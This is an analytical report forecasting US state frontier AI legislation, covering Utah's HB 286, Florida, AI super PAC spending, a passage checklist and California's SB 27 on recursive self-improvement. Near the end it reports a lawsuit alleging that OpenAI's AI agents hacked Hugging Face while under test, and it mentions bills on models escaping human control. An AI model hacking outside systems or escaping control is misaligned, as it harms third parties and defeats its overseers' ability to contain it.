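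Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed SB 315, the frontier AI bill with annual audits, even though its subject wasn't exempt. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

### Utah's HB 286

The clearest case of direct federal pressure is Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, as are the governor and the leaders of both chambers. Some accounts put the events in the wrong order.

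| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 27 | A House committee approved the bill 8–0 |
| About February 1 | White House officials began urging Fiefia to drop it |
| February 5 | The House "circled" the bill, holding it without a vote |
| February 12 | The White House sent a memo opposing it |
| March 6 | The session ended, and the bill died |

The White House memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no legal argument. It is addressed to Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored Utah's privacy law.

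House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill, or put it on hold, on February 5, a week before the memo, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The memo therefore can't have caused the hold, though it may have kept the bill from moving again. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places Snider's motion a few days after the memo.

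The earlier conversations could have caused it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks. According to a source familiar with the talks, one official said no change Fiefia could make would satisfy him.

Fiefia told NPR that the Utah AI bill never got a vote because of the administration's intervention. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that House Speaker Mike Schultz didn't go that far, but said he could understand the administration's concerns about states writing rules that affect national security. Republican leaders in Utah already had doubts about regulating how companies develop AI, so the White House may have strengthened an objection that some of them shared.

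HB 286 might have failed even without federal pressure, because it would also have needed votes from senators who rejected another Fiefia bill, HB 438. The White House memo didn't mention HB 438, which would have set safety rules for companion chatbots, an exempted subject. The bill passed the House 68–1 but failed in the Senate 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Still, federal pressure is the most likely reason the House never voted on HB 286, given the White House contacts, the unanimous committee vote and the sudden halt.

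The exemption for child safety didn't protect HB 286, even though the bill required child protection plans and Fiefia promoted it with the story of Adam Raine. The bill also covered catastrophic risks, which may be why the administration treated it as a frontier AI bill. So a sponsor can't count on the exemption just because part of a bill protects children.

The pressure also annoyed other Republicans. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease federal pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

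### Does Florida fit the same pattern?

Florida fits this pattern only partly. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, spent months promoting an "AI Bill of Rights" that included limits on companion chatbots. The state Senate passed it during the regular session, but the House never took it up. DeSantis then called a special session. The Senate passed a new version 37–1 on April 28 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House again refused to act.

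House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, cited Trump's order and said the issue was "bigger than just one state," according to the Miami Herald. The administration had also contacted Perez about the bill, News From The States reports, citing the Daily Signal.

However, the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, so Perez may have rejected the AI bill because DeSantis wanted it, and the order may have given him a good public explanation. He may also have agreed with the bill's critics. In *Profile in Courage* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised him for stopping a bill it considered too broad and vague.

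*Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that in November a new speaker, Sam Garrison, urged House members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Perez had said the state would have to act if Congress didn't, and Congress still hadn't passed a law. Garrison's position therefore fits either explanation, but it suggests Trump's order hasn't permanently settled the question in Florida.

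### Who spent money on the elections

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate directly to candidates. The two main networks each support both Republicans and Democrats.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

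Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

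The general election went worse for Leading the Future. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Most of the other general election money went to safe seats, where a win is little evidence that the spending had an effect.

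White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But most of the groups' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the result is weak evidence about voters' views on AI.

### California's legislative races

Technology companies did much better in California's legislative races, which matter more for state bills. California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Another committee, Grow California, spent $24 million, mainly from cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and venture capitalist Tim Draper. The two committees accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).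 Both committees supported moderate Democrats against more progressive ones, and almost all of their candidates won.

Labor leader Ada Briceño led Mark Pulido, her closest Democratic rival for an Assembly seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties, in her campaign's own polling in April. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June primary, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño blames this spending for Pulido's success in the primary. A campaign's own polls aren't very reliable, but $9.2 million is a huge sum for a legislative primary and probably had some effect.

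### Has the money changed a bill?

Neither network can be clearly linked to the failure or weakening of a particular state AI bill. The RAISE Act is the most obvious possible case, because Leading the Future spent so much against Bores. But Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to narrow the act in December 2025, six months before the primary, so his defeat can't explain the change. Leading the Future had started that August with about $100 million, and some legislators may have worried about becoming its next target, but the negotiations were private and there is no direct evidence of this.

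California's legislators passed several strict AI bills in August 2026, including SB 1119 on children's use of chatbots, after seeing how much technology companies had spent in the June primaries. The spending didn't stop those bills, though it may have led some legislators to weaken other bills or decide not to introduce them.

A researcher could measure how campaign money affects votes by comparing legislators who faced heavy spending by the technology industry with similar ones who didn't, before and after the money arrived. California will soon provide better data, because at least nine business-backed Democrats are joining its legislature and none has voted on a state AI bill yet.

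## What do these patterns predict for the next frontier AI bills?

At least one state will probably pass a new frontier AI law, or strengthen an existing one, by the end of 2027. The law will probably make developers publish more information or accept outside checks, but it probably won't let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model. California legislators proposed such a power on December 7, 2026, but no state has enacted one.

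The percentages for 2027 in this section are rough judgments, but they are specific enough for someone to check later.

### Starting from similar bills

Reference-class forecasting starts with the success rate of similar past bills (the reference class), then adjusts for what is different about the new one. A forecaster who starts instead with the bill's text, sponsor and opponents risks giving too much weight to something vivid, such as a cyberattack in that week's news. The choice of reference class changes the starting rate a lot.

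| Reference class | Became law |
|---|---|
| All AI bills, 2025 | 12% |
| Bills regulating private companies' use of AI, 2025 | 9–11% |
| Frontier AI proposals, 2024–2026 | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Frontier proposals known to have passed a chamber, with a final result | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Frontier proposals with a ban on unreasonably risky releases | 0 of 2 with the ban intact |

A bill introduced this month belongs with the 11 frontier proposals, not with the four that had already passed a chamber. For a bill that would restrict releases, the last row is the closest match, but its two cases are very little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It turns 0 of 2 into 1 of 4, or 25%, but moves 3 of 11 only from 27% to 31%.

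### The chance that at least one state acts

At least one state can be likely to pass a frontier AI law even when each bill is unlikely to pass. Suppose ten states each consider one bill, and each bill has a 10% chance of passing. If the results are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 65%.

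In practice, the bills' outcomes aren't independent. A federal law could block all ten, and a serious AI incident could help all ten pass. States also copy each other, and companies use one state's law to argue against a stricter one elsewhere, as OpenAI has done with Illinois's law.

Suppose Congress has a 50% chance of blocking every state frontier law. Each bill has a 20% chance of passing if Congress does nothing and no chance if it acts, so its overall chance is still 10%. But the chance that at least one passes falls to about 45%.

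| How the ten bills are related | Chance for each bill | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 65% |
| 50% chance that Congress blocks them all | 10% | 45% |
| All pass or all fail together | 10% | 10% |

In every row, an average of one of the ten bills passes. But when the bills depend on the same events, the laws tend to come in groups, and there are more years when no state passes one.

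### A checklist for frontier bills

The earlier cases suggest six signs that a frontier bill will become law:

1. Its sponsor belongs to the majority party and sits on a committee that reviews it.
2. The governor supports it.
3. It covers only the largest developers.
4. It doesn't let individuals sue.
5. At least one major developer supports it.
6. Another state has already enacted something similar.

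The table applies this list to five past bills. It leaves out committee seats because checking them would require each committee's membership list for each session.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-party sponsor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supportive governor | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
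| Largest developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No general right to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| A developer's support | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Enacted precedent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Vetoed | Became law | Became law after changes | Failed | Became law |

Suppose we predict that a bill will become law if it gets at least five yeses, counting "probably" as a yes. That rule is right about four of the five bills. It misses the RAISE Act, which had only three yeses in June 2025. By December, California had enacted SB 53 and Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to sign an amended RAISE Act. Those two changes would bring its total to five, but by then the result in New York was nearly settled.

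Illinois HB 4799 may be another bill whose outcome the rule predicts wrongly. It had the same precedents as SB 315 and required less of developers, but it failed, perhaps because legislators preferred SB 315. The rule also predicts Utah's outcome correctly but for the wrong reason, because the list doesn't include opposition from the White House.

Three of the items have the same answer for every bill, so they can't explain why some passed and others didn't. The governor's support does differ between the bills that passed and those that failed, but it is nearly the same thing as the result. SB 53 is marked as having Governor Newsom's support partly because he had asked for the expert report behind it, and that request was easier to read as support after he signed the bill.

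A list drawn from these cases will also fit them better than it fits new ones. Suppose someone tested 20 meaningless features, such as whether the sponsor's surname has an even number of letters. Each would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five results, so the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. The checklist's items have better reasons behind them, but testing the list requires bills that were not used to write it.

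### Massachusetts

The first test of these patterns will come by January 5, 2027, the deadline for Massachusetts to pass its economic development bill, with or without the Senate's frontier AI rules. Mendelsohn reports that negotiators were still working on the bill on December 3. Representative Aaron Michlewitz, one of the six negotiators, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, but Senator Michael Rodrigues, another negotiator, was optimistic.

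The delay is less of a warning sign than it would have been when lawmakers faced a July 31 deadline. New rules let them hold formal sessions on conference bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

The proposal does fairly well on the checklist. Its sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, belongs to the majority party and is one of the negotiators. Anthropic supports it, and three states have enacted similar rules on safety frameworks. However, no state requires outside experts to test the models themselves, and Governor Maura Healey left the rules out of her own economic proposal.

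The Massachusetts rules also grew stricter as the bill advanced, unlike those in California and New York. An earlier version, S 2630, only required developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, according to CSIS. The House may well want to move back toward that version.

For any of the frontier rules to become law, the larger bill must pass, negotiators must keep some of the rules, and Healey must accept them. If the chances of these are 60%, 50%, and 90%, the overall chance is 27%, which happens to match the starting rate for frontier proposals. The requirement for outside evaluations has a lower chance of surviving, perhaps 15%. If that requirement becomes law unchanged, this forecast will have relied too heavily on what happened in California and New York.

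### Michigan and New Jersey

Michigan's HB 4668 wasn't close to passing in June, and the state's two-year session ends this month, so supporters will probably need a new bill in January. They will also have to persuade a new governor, because Gretchen Whitmer couldn't run again. Michigan has perhaps a 5% chance of enacting a frontier AI law in 2027. If it does so without a developer's public support, such support will look like a much less useful item on the checklist.

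In July, Babwah Brennen listed New Jersey among three states considering proposals that could significantly change frontier or chatbot regulation. New Jersey's current two-year session began in 2026, according to MultiState, so a bill from this year can still pass in 2027. Democrats control the legislature and the governorship. But New Jersey was one of the two states where Eidelman and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of bills reached the floor, so a frontier law there has only about a 5% chance in 2027. A floor vote by summer would be a reason to raise that estimate, and enactment would suggest it was too low.

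### California's new bills

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most ambitious of the new proposals. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, introduced it on December 7, the first day of the new session. The bill deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable AI models. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its restrictions as "speed limits."

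A California bill would cover the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Each developer would report monthly how it divided its computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's emergency services office could then limit the share of computing power that goes to AI self-improvement and adjust the limit every quarter.

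Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them to have its models design and test new models. If the state limited this use to 20% of a developer's chips, the developer would have to move 10,000 chips to other work.

The office could also delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, or require the company to devote a minimum share of its computing to reducing risks. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes a broader power to limit the deployment of frontier models.

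SB 27 is one of more than a dozen AI bills that legislators introduced that day. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that others would place state evaluators inside large AI companies and make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. White lists bills that would add reporting duties to SB 53 and expand developers' liability. The new proposals would also temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

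SB 27 has some of the signs on the checklist. Its author belongs to the majority party, it covers only a few companies, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its official sponsors. The other two sponsors, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, have worked on frontier bills before. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, supports new AI rules, but that does not guarantee he would sign SB 27. The news accounts of its introduction name no developer that supports it, and no state has enacted a limit on computing.

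In 2026, legislators in Maine and New York voted to pause the construction of data centers. Maine's governor vetoed its bill, and New York's bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in July, so a legislative majority may not be enough to pause AI development either.

SB 27 has perhaps a 30% chance of becoming law in some form in 2027, and about a 10% chance of becoming law that year with binding limits on computing. The monthly reports are more likely to survive than the limits because they extend disclosure rules that companies already follow in California. If Becerra signs the bill with its limits intact, that will be strong evidence against the idea that frontier bills pass only after legislators remove the power to stop development. Since California has a two-year session, the bill could also stall in 2027 and pass in 2028.

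California has a better chance, around 55%, of strengthening its frontier rules through at least one of the new bills. If Massachusetts has a 27% chance of enacting some of its rules, the other states together have a 25% chance of acting, and all these results are independent, the chance that at least one state acts is 75%. But a federal law could stop every state from acting, so 70% is more reasonable. A year with no new or stronger frontier law would count against this forecast.

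### Which provisions will pass?

The contents of a new frontier AI law are easier to predict than which state will pass it. CSIS compared nine state, international and company proposals and found that all of them included published safety frameworks. The states disagree much more about outside audits.

| Provision | Record so far | Forecast through 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
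| Published safety framework | In all three laws | 95% chance that the next state's first broad frontier law includes it | A broad law without one |
| Incident reports | In all three laws | 90% chance that the same law includes them | A broad law without them |
| Required outside audits or evaluations | In one of the three laws | 55% chance that no second state requires them | Another state enacts the requirement |
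| Licenses for developers or models | One failed New York bill | 98% chance that no state requires them | Any state licensing law |
| New liability for harm caused by a frontier model | One failed New York bill, and new proposals in California | 90% chance that no state creates it | A law that makes developers pay damages or face charges for such harm |
| Power to block a release or limit computing | Vetoed in California, removed in New York | 90% chance that no state grants it | A law that grants either power |

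Audit requirements have roughly even odds of becoming law. Illinois enacted them with support from developers, but California and New York dropped them, and Massachusetts could easily do the same.

A single result can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, because forecasts like that should fail 30% of the time. A fairer test is to score all the forecasts together. The Brier score squares the gap between each forecast and its result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares. If at least one state acts, the 70% forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09. If none does, it scores 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would give an average of 0.25.

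### What could break the pattern?

The incidents of 2026 could help stricter bills. Bonta recently sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor models it was testing and that its AI agents then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Focal News reports that the National Security Agency warned in early December that AI threatens some forms of encryption. Legislators can now cite specific failures when arguing that a company's published safety plan isn't enough.

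So far, though, such events have led to weaker measures than those first proposed. The White House considered requiring government reviews after Anthropic restricted Mythos, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary program, according to CSIS. An incident that killed people or shut down a major service could have a much larger effect, and would justify raising the 10% estimate for limits on development.

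Developers' own warnings could matter too. Becker said his talks with AI companies had shown how "terrified" they were of the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, argued that companies skip basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. If so, a company that wouldn't adopt a limit alone might welcome one that also applied to its rivals.

But companies that call for regulation often disagree about a particular bill, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in Massachusetts. If two or more of the five developers covered by SB 27 publicly supported its computing limits, that would be better evidence that the limits will pass than another general warning. If legislators pass the limits over the objections of all five, the checklist gives too much weight to developers' support.

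Public opinion is probably a weaker guide. Bans on police chokeholds, for example, often failed despite public support. A poll can show that voters like the idea of AI safety rules without showing that they would vote against a legislator who blocked them. Polls would deserve more weight if popular frontier bills started passing despite opposition from governors and developers.

A federal law would change more of these forecasts than any other single event. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 27's computing limits fit that description almost exactly. In July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according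 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has Democratic support, but it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

If the next Congress enacts a similar standard that overrides state laws, most of the state forecasts will stop being useful. A federal law that sets only minimum requirements would be different, since states could still add stricter ones.

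Courts could also treat disclosure rules differently from limits on development. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, an investment firm with a financial interest in the question, argues that state AI laws can unduly burden interstate trade. That argument applies more strongly to SB 27 than to SB 53, because SB 27 would limit how companies build their models. A ruling against such limits might leave the disclosure laws in place. But if a court found that requiring companies to publish a safety framework is also an undue burden, it would undermine the one provision that every state with a broad frontier law has adopted.
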